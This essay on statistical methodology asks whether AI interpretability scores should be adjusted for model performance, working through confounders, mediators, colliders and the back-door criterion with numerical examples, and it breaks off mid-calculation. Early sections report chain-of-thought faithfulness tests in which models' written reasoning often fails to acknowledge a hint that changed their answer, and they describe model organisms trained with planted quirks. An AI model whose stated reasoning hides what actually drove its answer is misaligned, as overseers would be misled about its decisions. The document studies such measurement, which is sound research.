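# Should interpretability scores be adjusted for model performance?

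## What interpretability scores measure and how they are adjusted for performance

Interpretability research studies how AI models produce their outputs and how well people can understand the process. Most of these models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. People can't understand a model just by reading these numbers, so researchers build tools and explanations. An interpretability score measures how well people or tools can understand a model, or how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Researchers use these scores to compare models, training methods and interpretability tools.

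Interpretability scores often rise or fall with performance, meaning how well the models do their tasks, which makes comparisons between models hard to judge. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve language models 498 multiple-choice questions and measured each model's accuracy and how often its written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. DeepSeek-R1 was 86.9% accurate and acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases. NVIDIA's smaller Nemotron-Nano-9B was 72.4% accurate and acknowledged it in 60.9%. DeepSeek-R1's interpretability score, the acknowledgment rate, is therefore 13.9 points higher.

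Young reports the two sets of figures but does not fit a line through them. A straight-line fit across the twelve models shows acknowledgment rising by about 1.2 points for each point of accuracy, so the gap in accuracy alone predicts a lead of about 18 points for DeepSeek-R1. Subtracting this predicted lead to adjust for accuracy puts DeepSeek-R1 about 4 points behind, which is well within the scatter of the models around the line (roughly 11 points).

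DeepSeek-R1's lead may have been a spurious result of comparing models of unequal skill, or it may have been real, because whatever made the model more accurate could also have made its reasoning more open. The adjustment subtracts the same amount in either case, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Families of score

A faithfulness test checks an explanation against the process that it describes. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer, and it is not obvious that this text reflects what produced the answer. Young's test introduces a known influence. The model answers a question once without help. It then receives the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, for instance that a Stanford professor favours it. If the answer switches to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it, and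 another language model judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The score is

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

Scores depend a good deal on the choice of judge. Two ways of judging the same 10,276 influenced answers gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were 68.3% and 98.9%. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence, even before adjusting for performance.

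Other scores depend on whether people can predict what a part of the model responds to. The parts in question are usually features, and these need some explaining. At each stage of its work a network holds a list of numbers, its activations. A single position in the list, a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that splits this activity into more readable pieces. It learns a large dictionary of directions, the features, and rewrites each list of activations $h$ as a sum of a few of them:

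$$\hat{h} = b + Dz.$$

The columns of $D$ are the features, $z$ records how strongly each is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training brings the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while penalising the use of many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one thing, such as traffic lights. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of the technique.

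*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) tested that hope with human participants. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image that activated it. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image. A click in a region of average activity scores 0.5, the chance level, and a click on the peak scores 1.

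Language models can score interpretability in place of people. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model describes the passages that most activate a neuron, then uses only that description to sort 20 new passages. Half of these activate the neuron, so guessing would get half right. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a similar automated score five times on one autoencoder and found little noise. The mean was 0.839, and a difference of more than about 0.016 between two single runs would be unlikely to come from chance. A score needs more than repeatability, though. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that kept some weights at or near random values, and the partly random versions did as well.

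The remaining family avoids the problem of not knowing the right answer, because researchers choose it in advance. They train a model to have a particular behaviour, which makes it a "model organism", and then test whether an interpretability tool can recover that behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 such models with harmless quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

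One of their tools was a version of the logit lens, which translates a language model's intermediate activations into words. A language model processes text through a series of layers, then converts the last layer's activations into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the difference in activations between the altered model and the original, took the 100 top-ranked words and added up the probability on those related to the quirk. Identifying the related words requires already knowing the quirk, so this score measures how visible the behaviour is to an informed reader. For other tools they used a stricter procedure, in which a language model that had not been told the quirk guessed it from the tool's output and a second model graded the guess.

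These families of scores measure different quantities. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can have a clear meaning, or be useful for controlling a model, without being part of the model's normal computation. There is no reason to expect all the scores to relate to performance in the same way.

### Performance and the unit of comparison

Task performance is how well a model does the task on which researchers test it, usually measured by accuracy. Capability is performance across many tasks. The two can differ, and both are separate from how often a model shows a planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues tuned their training so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) measures capability separately, with a general-knowledge exam and a test of conversation. Two models can match on the planted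 behaviour even if one has lost much of its ability to hold a conversation, so a claim to have controlled for performance is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of performance.

What each data point represents also matters. A comparison across models has one score and one accuracy per model, as in the DeepSeek example, and may include only a dozen models. A comparison across a single model's answers has thousands of points, each with its own score and marked right or wrong, but the difficulty of the question affects both the score and correctness. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) controls for difficulty by generating 16 chains of thought for each question. It then subtracts the question's average from correctness and from each measurement of the reasoning, such as its length, so that answers are compared only with others to the same question. A pattern at one level need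 not hold at the other. For example, more accurate models could write more faithful reasoning even if, within each model, correct answers came with less faithful reasoning.

### Five forms of adjustment

Adjustment is any step that holds performance fixed in a comparison. Four hypothetical models illustrate its main forms. A laboratory trained two by an old method and two by a new one.

| Model | Method (old 0, new 1) | Accuracy | Score | Method residual | Score residual |
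|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 52 | 0 | +2 |
| B | 0 | 70 | 58 | −0.5 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 70 | 58 | +0.5 | −2 |
| D | 1 | 80 | 72 | 0 | +2 |

The new method averages 65 and the old one 55. The usual way to adjust is to add accuracy to a regression as a covariate, that is, as a further explanatory variable:

$$\text{score} = a + b \cdot \text{method} + c \cdot \text{accuracy} + \text{error}.$$

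The coefficient $b$ is the difference between the methods at equal accuracy. For these four models, $c$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so adjusting for accuracy removes the entire ten-point lead.

Partial correlation expresses the same adjustment as a correlation, and the last two columns of the table show where it comes from. Fit a line that predicts the score from accuracy, and keep what the line misses: these leftovers are the residuals. Model A's accuracy predicts a score of 50, its actual score is 52, and the residual is +2. Do the same for the method, treated as a number. Then correlate the two columns of residuals. Method and score have an ordinary correlation of 0.68, but their residuals have a correlation of exactly 0. A formula gives the same result from the three ordinary correlations, with $X$ for method, $Y$ for score and $P$ for performance:

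$$r_{XY \cdot P} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XP}\, r_{YP}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{XP}^2)(1 - r_{YP}^2)}}.$$

The result of an adjustment depends heavily on which variable is controlled for. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) looked for measurements of a model's activations that predict how well researchers can steer its behaviour. One measurement had a partial correlation of 0.33 with steering success when they controlled for differences between datasets, but only 0.07 when they controlled for differences between layers instead.

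The adjusted result also depends on whether the analyst models the relationship with performance as a straight line or a curve. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tests whether a measure of diversity between two models predicts how much their failures coincide. The correlation was −0.269 without controls. When the controls included capability as a straight line, the correlation was −0.077, which is compatible with zero. When capability was modeled as a curve instead, it was −0.140, and zero was no longer a compatible value.

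A second approach is to divide. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, score circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that are supposed to carry out a task, by the share of the full model's performance that they reproduce:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}.$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the output favours one answer over another, and "nothing" is the model with every component disabled. A circuit in a weak model can score as high as one in a strong model, because each is measured against its own model. However, ratios remove the influence of performance only if the score is proportional to performance, and they become unstable when the denominator is near zero. Dividing score by accuracy for the four invented models puts the new method slightly ahead, 0.864 to 0.848, whereas regression showed no difference.

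Some normalisations do not adjust for the model's performance. Colin and colleagues anchor their scale at chance, which corrects for how easily a participant could succeed without understanding the feature but does not account for the model's accuracy.

Matching compares only models that perform about equally well. In the table, these are B and C, which both have 70% accuracy and a score of 58. Researchers who train their own models can create such pairs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares models in which most connections are zero with ordinary models that have a similar error in predicting text. The result again depends on what is matched. The sparse model in *Sparse Transformer* scores 0.866, while an ordinary model matched on prediction error scores 0.605 and one matched on width, a measure of size, scores 0.667.

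Stratification means sorting the data into performance bands, making the comparison within each band, and reporting the results separately or averaging them. Every band must contain both kinds of model, so stratification would fail on the invented example, where only the old method appears at 60% and only the new one at 80%. The bands can also be based on task difficulty. Mueller and colleagues analyse the easy and challenging parts of a school science test separately because accuracy on them differs so much (93% and 79% for the model Llama-3.1 8B).

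Filtering keeps only one group of examples, usually those the model answers correctly. In another part of *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues discard every example where the model gives a wrong output for the original input or for any of the altered versions the test requires. This is sensible if the aim is to explain how a model succeeds. But Llama-3.1 8B gets 96% of the additions right and Gemma-2 2B only 65%, so the filter removes far more examples for Gemma, and the two models' scores are no longer based on the same questions.

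### How to read a causal diagram

All five techniques are arithmetic, and none of them can establish whether accuracy ought to be held fixed. That requires a claim about causes, which a causal diagram can express compactly. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second, and a missing arrow means that there is no direct effect. Two variables can be associated because a chain of arrows leads from one to the other, or because arrows lead to both from a common source.

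Before drawing anything, a researcher should settle the estimand, the exact quantity that the study is trying to estimate. For the invented models it might be the change in score that would follow if the laboratory trained the same model by the new method instead of the old. Performance can then stand in several positions:

- A confounder is a common cause of the thing compared and the outcome: method ← accuracy → score.
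- A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces part or all of its effect: method → accuracy → score.
- A collider is a variable with two or more causes: method → accuracy ← data quality.

Accuracy is a collider when method and data quality both affect it. Among models with the same accuracy, those with a worse method tend to have had better data, since something must have made up for the method. Holding accuracy fixed therefore makes method and data quality appear related even if they are not. If data quality also affects the score, this creates a false link between method and score.

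Suppose the laboratory tried its new method only on models that were already its most accurate, and that accurate models score higher anyway. Accuracy is then a confounder, and the ten-point lead is spurious. If the models instead started out alike and the method made them more accurate, which in turn raised their scores, then accuracy is a mediator and the method did add ten points. The table is the same in both cases, so the laboratory has to check its records, especially for whether the difference in accuracy existed before it applied the method. DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron-Nano-9B are a harder case because they come from different companies and differ in size, architecture and training.

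## When performance is a confounder, a mediator or a collider

We can quantify these cases with a linear model. Let $X$ be the thing compared, such as model size or training method, $P$ performance and $S$ the interpretability score, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The number on each arrow in a diagram is then how many standard deviations the variable at its head changes when the variable at its tail increases by one standard deviation.

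The calculations need only two rules. The first comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright and gives the correlation between two variables: multiply the numbers along each open path between them, then add the products. A path that runs into a collider is closed and contributes nothing. The second rule gives the coefficient on $X$ when a regression predicts $S$ from both $X$ and $P$:

$$\beta_{SX \cdot P} = \frac{r_{XS} - r_{XP}\, r_{PS}}{1 - r_{XP}^2}.$$

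Without $P$ in the regression, the coefficient on $X$ is the correlation $r_{XS}$. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses these rules to work out what adding a control variable does in each of 18 small diagrams. Performance fits the role of the control variable in several of them.

### Two diagrams with the same data

Suppose first that performance is a mediator. Raising $X$ by one unit raises $P$ by 0.8, raising $P$ by one unit raises $S$ by 0.5, and $X$ affects $S$ in no other way:

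$$X \xrightarrow{\;0.8\;} P \xrightarrow{\;0.5\;} S.$$

The correlation between $X$ and $S$ is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A laboratory that raised $X$ by one unit would see scores rise by 0.40, so the unadjusted coefficient is correct. The adjusted coefficient is

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.64} = 0,$$

which means that the adjustment has removed the whole effect.

Now reverse the first arrow, so that performance is a confounder:

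$$X \xleftarrow{\;0.8\;} P \xrightarrow{\;0.5\;} S.$$

All three correlations and both coefficients (0.40 and 0) stay the same. But changing $X$ now has no effect on $S$, so 0 is the correct estimate and 0.40 is spurious.

The data alone therefore cannot determine whether to adjust, however many models a study includes. Some statistical methods try to learn the causal diagram from the data first, but Guo, Lundborg and Zhao (2022) point out in *Confounder Selection* that these methods typically narrow the options to a class of diagrams without settling which variables to adjust for. Researchers need information from another source, such as the laboratory's records or an experiment that changes $X$.

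Adjusting for a mediator can also reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose that $X$ is model size, which raises the score by 0.40 through performance, as before, but also lowers it directly by 0.30, perhaps because there is more to understand in a larger model. The total effect is 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10, while the adjusted coefficient is −0.30. A study that adjusted for performance would report that larger models score lower, although enlarging a model would raise its score.

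Adjusting for a mediator can move an estimate away from zero, although epidemiologists have often assumed that it does the reverse. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show this in *Not always towards the null* with a simulated study in which education reduces smoking, smoking raises the risk of breast cancer, and education raises the risk by other routes. More educated women had a risk 2 percentage points higher before adjustment for smoking and 13 points higher after it. Adjustment shrinks the estimate when the path through the mediator works in the same direction as the remaining paths, and enlarges it or changes its sign when they work in opposite directions.

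### A correlation created by adjustment

For the collider case, let $U$ be something nobody has measured, such as the quality of the training data. $X$ and $U$ are independent, each raises performance by 0.6, and $U$ also raises the score by 0.6:

$$X \xrightarrow{\;0.6\;} P \xleftarrow{\;0.6\;} U \xrightarrow{\;0.6\;} S.$$

$X$ has no effect on $S$. The only path between them runs into the collider $P$, so their correlation is 0 and the unadjusted coefficient is right. The other correlations are $r_{XP} = 0.6$ and, through $U$, $r_{PS} = 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. Adjusting for performance gives

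$$\beta_{SX \cdot P} = \frac{0 - 0.6 \times 0.36}{1 - 0.36} = -\frac{0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.6}{0.64} \approx -0.34.$$

The negative sign comes from the trade-off between method and data quality among equally accurate models. At fixed performance, each extra unit of $X$ goes with 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56, fewer units of $U$. Each unit of $U$ adds 0.6 to the score, so this trade-off lowers the expected score by 0.56 × 0.6, or about 0.34, per unit of $X$.

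If $X$ is a training method, a researcher who matched models on accuracy would conclude that the method makes models harder to interpret, even though it has no effect on the score. If the researcher could measure data quality and add it to the regression, the coefficient on $X$ would return to 0.

Performance can be a mediator and a collider at once. If we add an arrow from $P$ to $S$ with strength 0.5, the total effect of $X$ becomes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The unadjusted coefficient is also 0.30, but the adjusted coefficient is still −0.34. The adjusted coefficient is wrong even as an estimate of the direct effect of $X$ at fixed performance, which is 0 here.

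In the version without that extra arrow, $X$ and $S$ are uncorrelated until $P$ enters the regression. This pattern is some evidence for a collider, because a confounder would produce it only by coincidence. If $P$ raised $X$ by 0.6 and $S$ by about 0.56, and $X$ lowered $S$ by 0.34, the two influences would cancel. Every correlation would then match the collider example, but −0.34 would be the correct answer. With a dozen models, it would also be hard to tell a true zero from noise.

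### Performance as a marker of something else

Performance may cause neither $X$ nor $S$ and still be related to both. Let $C$ be a laboratory's resources. Well-resourced laboratories adopt a new training method more often ($C$ raises $X$ by 0.8), do other things that improve interpretability scores ($C$ raises $S$ by 0.5), and build more accurate models ($C$ raises $P$ by 0.7). The method itself has no effect on the score, so the unadjusted coefficient of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 is spurious. Adjusting for performance gives

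$$\frac{0.40 - 0.56 \times 0.35}{1 - 0.56^2} \approx 0.30.$$

Adjusting for performance removes only a quarter of the bias. If resources raised performance by 0.9 instead of 0.7, the adjusted coefficient would be 0.16, which is still too high. Cinelli and colleagues state the general rule that controlling for an effect of a variable partially controls for the variable itself. Measurement error in the accuracy test also weakens the adjustment, because a noisy test is a weaker marker of resources.

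The problem is harder when $X$ also affects the marker, a case economists call proxy control. Suppose the method really raises the score by 0.20 and performance by 0.4, while resources raise the method's use by 0.5, the score by 0.5 and performance by 0.6. The unadjusted coefficient is 0.45 and the adjusted one 0.14. Both are wrong, but the adjusted one is closer to 0.20. If resources raised the method's use by only 0.1, the coefficients would be 0.25 and 0.08, and the unadjusted one would be closer. Whether to adjust therefore depends on how much confounding there is, which the researcher couldn't measure.

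### The back-door criterion

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a general test for whether a set of control variables is adequate. A back-door path is a path between $X$ and $S$ that starts with an arrow pointing into $X$, such as $X \leftarrow P \rightarrow S$. As Cinelli and colleagues state the criterion, a set of controls $Z$ satisfies it if

1. no variable in $Z$ is an effect of $X$, whether direct or indirect, and
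2. $Z$ blocks every back-door path.

A path is blocked if $Z$ contains a mediator or common cause on that path. It is also blocked if it has a collider and $Z$ contains neither that collider nor any of its effects.

When a set passes, the researcher can calculate what an experiment would find from data that involved no experiment:

$$E[S \mid do(X = x)] = E_Z\big[\,E[S \mid X = x, Z]\,\big].$$

The notation $do(X = x)$ means setting $X$ to $x$ by intervention, as a laboratory does when it chooses how to train a model. The right-hand side takes the average score at $X = x$ within each level of the controls $Z$, then averages across levels, weighting each by how common it is. If the relationships are linear, the effect of $X$ is its coefficient in a regression that also includes $Z$.

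In the mediator and collider examples, performance fails the first condition because it is an effect of $X$. Neither example has an open back-door path, so the correct choice is to control for nothing. When performance is a confounder, it passes both conditions. When it is a marker of laboratory resources and $X$ doesn't affect it, it passes the first condition but fails the second, because controlling for it leaves the path through resources partly open.

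The answer also depends on which effect one wants to estimate. Suppose model size affects both accuracy and the interpretability score, and accuracy also affects the score. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, describes a diagram with the same structure. Size confounds the effect of accuracy on the score, so a regression estimating that effect must include size. But accuracy mediates the effect of size, so a regression estimating the total effect of size must leave accuracy out. Estimating both effects therefore requires separate regressions.

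Applying the criterion requires a complete diagram, which researchers rarely have. Guo and colleagues describe a fallback by VanderWeele and Shpitser, the disjunctive cause criterion, under which researchers adjust for every measured variable that precedes $X$ and causes $X$, the outcome or both. This is enough to control confounding if some subset of the measured variables would be enough and no effects cancel exactly. For a comparison of training methods, the variables might include the starting model, the training data and the computing budget. They would not include accuracy after training, because it doesn't precede the method.

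### Good, bad and neutral controls

Cinelli and colleagues call a control good if adding it reduces bias, bad if it increases bias, and neutral if it doesn't change bias in a large sample. The table applies their formulas to performance. The last four rows are new cases. Three assume that $X$ raises the score by 0.40, and one assumes that it has no effect.

| Position of performance | True total effect | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Type of control |
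|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | good |
| Marker of a confounder | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | good, but incomplete |
| Mediator | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | bad |
| Collider | 0 | 0 | −0.34 | bad |
| Cause of $X$ only, with a hidden confounder | 0 | 0.20 | 0.56 | bad |
| Effect of the score | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 | bad |
| Effect of $X$ only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | neutral |
| Cause of the score only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | neutral |

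Adjusting for performance can increase bias when performance is a cause of $X$ only, which is perhaps the least intuitive case. Suppose a laboratory assigns its new method largely according to the accuracy of earlier models (0.8), this accuracy does not affect the score, and something unmeasured affects both the method (0.5) and the score (0.4). Adjusting for the earlier accuracy removes 64% of the variation in $X$, so the hidden confounder accounts for a larger share of the rest. The bias grows from 0.20 to 0.20/0.36, or 0.56.

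Performance could be an effect of the score if, for example, developers used what they understood about a model to fix its mistakes. If the effect of the score on performance has a strength of 0.5, adjusting for performance shrinks the estimate from 0.40 to 0.31. Adjustment would not create an apparent effect where none existed, so a test of whether $X$ matters at all would remain valid.

Neutral controls still affect precision. If $X$ raises performance by 0.8 and performance has no other link to the score, controlling for performance makes the standard error of the coefficient on $X$ about two-thirds larger. If performance instead raises the score by 0.5 and is independent of $X$, controlling for it makes the standard error about 16% smaller.

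The term "bad control" is older than this classification. Cinelli and colleagues quote the economists Angrist and Pischke, who use it for variables that are outcomes of the treatment and recommend controls that were already fixed when the treatment was determined. Their recommendation is a useful first check, and it excludes accuracy after training as a control. But it has exceptions, since the table contains a harmless control that $X$ affects and a harmful one that precedes $X$.

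In epidemiology, Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009) defined overadjustment bias narrowly, as the bias that results from controlling for an intermediate variable on a causal path from exposure to outcome, or for a proxy that it affects. They called adjustments that don't affect bias but may affect precision "unnecessary adjustment". By their definition, only the mediator row of the table is overadjustment. Smit and colleagues follow a later, broader usage that also covers adjusting for colliders, variables that affect only the exposure, and effects of the outcome.

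Agreed definitions have not been enough to change practice. *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health* found that only four of 84 reviews had clearly defined both their confounders and their mediators, and that two had drawn causal diagrams.

### Whether to adjust for everything that came first

A researcher may know how accurate a model was before a laboratory applied the method under study, as well as after training. From 2008 onwards, statisticians argued at length, and heatedly, about whether an analyst should adjust for every variable measured beforehand.

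Donald Rubin advised adjusting for every measured characteristic that was set before treatment. Rubin (2008), in *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis*, argues that researchers should design observational studies to resemble randomised experiments, without looking at the outcomes. Randomisation balances all such characteristics between the groups on average, so researchers should try to balance the ones they measured. Rubin also argued that Bayesian statistics requires conditioning on everything observed, and called leaving covariates out "nonscientific ad hockery".

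Pearl (2009), in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, replied with a counterexample whose diagram, drawn out, has the shape of a letter M:

$$X \leftarrow U_1 \rightarrow P \leftarrow U_2 \rightarrow S.$$

Here $P$ precedes $X$ but affects neither $X$ nor $S$. It is a collider between two hidden causes, so adjusting for it opens a path that was closed. Pearl took an example from Rubin's own work on tobacco litigation, which included seat-belt use as a covariate. Wearing a seat belt causes neither smoking nor lung disease, but it may reflect attitudes to social norms, which influence smoking, and attitudes to health, which influence lung disease. Adjusting for seat-belt use could create an association between smoking and lung disease that is not due to smoking's effect.

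Rubin thought such structures very rare. Andrew Gelman, a former student of his, also preferred to control for all the available earlier predictors. The M-shaped diagram requires its two hidden causes to be unconnected, and Gelman (2009), in *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference*, doubts that any two variables in social science truly are. Pearl replied in the comments that researchers do know in practice when adjustment is likely to do harm. They can tell that adjusting for seat-belt use is risky, for example, because they know that seat belts don't cause smoking.

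Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, moved the argument on by calculating the size of the bias. If the four arrows have strengths $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ from left to right, and the true effect of $X$ is 0, the adjusted coefficient is

$$-\frac{abcd}{1 - (ab)^2}.$$

A product of four correlations is usually small. If all four are 0.3, the bias is about −0.008. They then made $P$ a real confounder as well, with every arrow at 0.2. The bias was 0.056 without adjusting for $P$ and −0.0017 with adjustment. They concluded that adjusting for all the earlier variables is reasonable except in extreme cases.

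Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted the algebra but rejected the conclusion. Pearl compared the bias from adjusting with the confounding bias that would exist if the two hidden causes were correlated. By the formula in the comment, the bias from adjusting is about 20% to 30% of the confounding bias for correlations of 0.2 to 0.3, and about 69% to 92% for correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 (the percentages printed there are somewhat higher). Pearl also objected that Ding and Miratrix had mostly considered positive correlations, for which the two biases partly cancel. With other combinations of signs, they add up.

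Ding and Miratrix conceded in *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment* (2015) that the bias can be large when the variables determine one another almost completely or when the signs are unfavourable, but they considered both situations uncommon in social science. In *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes* (2015), Thoemmes tried almost 27 million combinations of positive and negative strengths in a diagram that allowed for confounding and correlated hidden causes. Adjusting reduced the bias by at least 0.05 in 50% of them, made little difference in 41% and increased it by at least 0.05 in 9%. The combinations came from a grid of invented values, so these percentages are not the odds for a real study. Thoemmes still recommended drawing the diagram, because nothing in the data would show that a study belonged to the 9%.

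The exception for near-determined systems deserves more weight for AI models than it gets in social science, because the computing power and data that go into a model can predict its accuracy closely. With all four strengths at 0.7, the M-shaped diagram gives a bias of −0.32, about forty times the bias when they are all 0.3. Adjusting for a model's earlier accuracy is still a sensible default when that accuracy plausibly influenced both the choice of method and the score, because leaving out a strong confounder also causes serious bias.

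The dispute is not a reason to adjust for accuracy after training when estimating a total effect. Pearl considers it a classic rule not to adjust for variables on the causal pathway, and Gelman reports that Rubin also advised against controlling for variables that follow the treatment.

### Which diagram fits AI models?

Developers fix a model's size before they train it, and its final accuracy comes afterwards, so the causal arrow runs from size to accuracy. Accuracy is a mediator if it, or the skill it measures, affects the score. It is also a collider if something else, such as data quality or the complexity of the rule the network learned, affects both accuracy and the score. Both conditions are plausible, so the case in which a true effect of 0.30 became −0.34 is a more realistic warning than the case in which accuracy is only a mediator.

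Raw comparisons between sizes can still be confounded, because large models tend to come from well-funded developers, who may also use better data and more elaborate training. The direct remedy is to compare sizes within one family of models that share a developer and a training recipe. When existing models come from many developers, as Young's twelve did, the best argument for adjusting for accuracy is that it may roughly indicate differences in recipe. But accuracy also reflects size, so this adjustment is a form of proxy control, and the adjusted coefficient could be closer to the truth or further from it than the unadjusted one.

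With training methods, past performance often does influence the choice. A laboratory may try a new method only on its most accurate model, or stop training once accuracy on a set of test questions levels off, in which case accuracy along the way determines the length of training. But the cause in these examples is accuracy at an earlier time. If $P_0$ is accuracy before the method and $P_1$ accuracy after it, the diagram contains

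$$P_0 \rightarrow X \rightarrow P_1,$$

and $P_0$ may affect the score as well. A researcher should then adjust for $P_0$ and leave $P_1$ out. Using $P_1$ because it is the only figure published also subtracts whatever part of the method's effect passes through accuracy.

Developers choose a network's architecture, the arrangement of its components, before training, as they do its size, though pilot runs may guide them. They seldom release models that perform badly, so a study of released models has already restricted $P$ before any regression. An architecture with a handicap will appear in such a sample mainly when something else, such as better data, compensated for it. Cinelli and colleagues note that selecting on a bad control causes bias just as adjusting for it does, although the size and sign of the bias may differ. Leaving accuracy out of the regression does not remove this bias;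 to do that, the researcher would need the failed models too.

Interpretability tools are the exception, because researchers usually apply them to a finished model, whose accuracy was determined before the tool was used. If they apply every tool to every model, accuracy can't differ between the tools, so it can't confound the comparison. Adjusting for it doesn't bias the estimate and may make it more precise. If they instead reserve one tool for the strongest models, accuracy influences which tool a model gets, and it is a confounder if it also affects the score. They should then adjust for the accuracy of the original model. Accuracy after a tool has altered the model is a different variable, because the tool can affect it. For example, replacing a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the model worse at its task.

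## What an adjusted comparison estimates

A company choosing between two finished models may want to predict whether the more accurate one will also be easier to understand. It will use the model with whatever accuracy it has, so it should compare the unadjusted scores, and it doesn't need to know what caused the difference. A laboratory deciding whether to adopt a new training method needs the method's total effect on the scores. It has to account for confounders, but it has no reason to subtract the part of the effect that comes through accuracy, because adopting the method would produce that part too.

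Researchers might hold final performance fixed to answer a narrower question, which is whether a training method helps understanding other than by improving performance. They might ask this because more accurate models will probably arrive anyway, so a method that only raises accuracy would add little. The effect they want to estimate is called a direct effect, and comparing models of equal accuracy estimates it correctly only under strong assumptions.

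### Total and direct effects

Let $S(x, p)$ be the score a model would have if researchers set its training method to $x$ and its performance to $p$. Let $P(x)$ be the performance it would reach by itself under method $x$. With 0 for the old method and 1 for the new one,

$$\text{total effect} = E\big[S(1, P(1)) - S(0, P(0))\big],$$

$$\text{controlled direct effect at } p = E\big[S(1, p) - S(0, p)\big],$$

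where $E$ is the average over models. Take a single invented model that would reach 70% accuracy under the old method and 80% under the new one, with these scores:

| Method | Score at 70% accuracy | Score at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 55 | 60 |
| New | 58 | 65 |

The total effect is 65 − 55 = 10 points. The controlled direct effect is 3 points at 70% accuracy and 5 points at 80%, so a study that reports a single direct effect should state the accuracy at which it applies, unless the effect is the same at every level. The natural direct effect, which holds each model at the accuracy it would have reached under the old method, is 3 points. The remaining 7 points of the total effect come through performance.

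The laboratory could observe the scores of 55 and 65 by training the model both ways. To observe the other two scores, it would have to change the accuracy artificially. It could lower the new model's accuracy to 70% by stopping training early or by mislabelling some of the training data, and these two methods might well produce models with different scores. In that case, the direct effect has no definite value until the researcher specifies how to hold accuracy fixed.

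*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states the assumption that a study needs in order to estimate a controlled direct effect, known as sequential ignorability. If $C$ stands for the variables measured before the laboratory chose the method, the assumption has two parts:

$$X \perp S(x,p) \mid C, \qquad P \perp S(x,p) \mid X, C.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". In words, $C$ includes every common cause of the method and the score, and $C$ and the method together include every common cause of performance and the score. This amounts to treating the data as if the laboratory had assigned both the method and the level of accuracy at random. If the relationships are also linear, the controlled direct effect is the coefficient on $X$ in a regression that includes $P$ and $C$.

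The condition on performance is much harder to meet. A laboratory can assign training methods at random, which removes any common cause of method and score, but it can't assign accuracy at random. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) makes the general point that researchers often cannot fully control confounding between mediator and outcome, even when they randomise the exposure. A well-run experiment can therefore estimate the total effect reliably but not the direct effect. For example, if a model's random starting weights affect both its accuracy and its score, the adjusted estimate will have the collider bias described earlier.

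### When the method affects a common cause

If researchers have measured a common cause of performance and the score, they can usually add it to the regression. This fails when the thing under study affects the common cause. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* gives the example of a therapy that aims to reduce stress at work by teaching coping skills. The therapy also creates a bond between patient and therapist, which may affect both the skills and the stress.

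For AI models, the intermediate variable $L$ might be how far training moved the network's weights from their starting values. Suppose that

$$L = 0.6X + \text{noise},$$

$$P = 0.3X + 0.4L + \text{noise},$$

$$S = 0.5L + 0.2P + \text{noise},$$

with the noise set so that each variable has variance 1. The method raises performance by 0.3 directly and by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 through $L$, or 0.54 altogether. It raises the score by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 without passing through performance and by 0.54 × 0.2 = 0.108 through performance. The total effect is therefore about 0.41 and the direct effect is 0.30.

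Neither of the obvious regressions gives 0.30. With $P$ as the only control, the coefficient on $X$ is

$$\frac{0.408 - 0.54 \times 0.49}{1 - 0.54^2} \approx 0.20,$$

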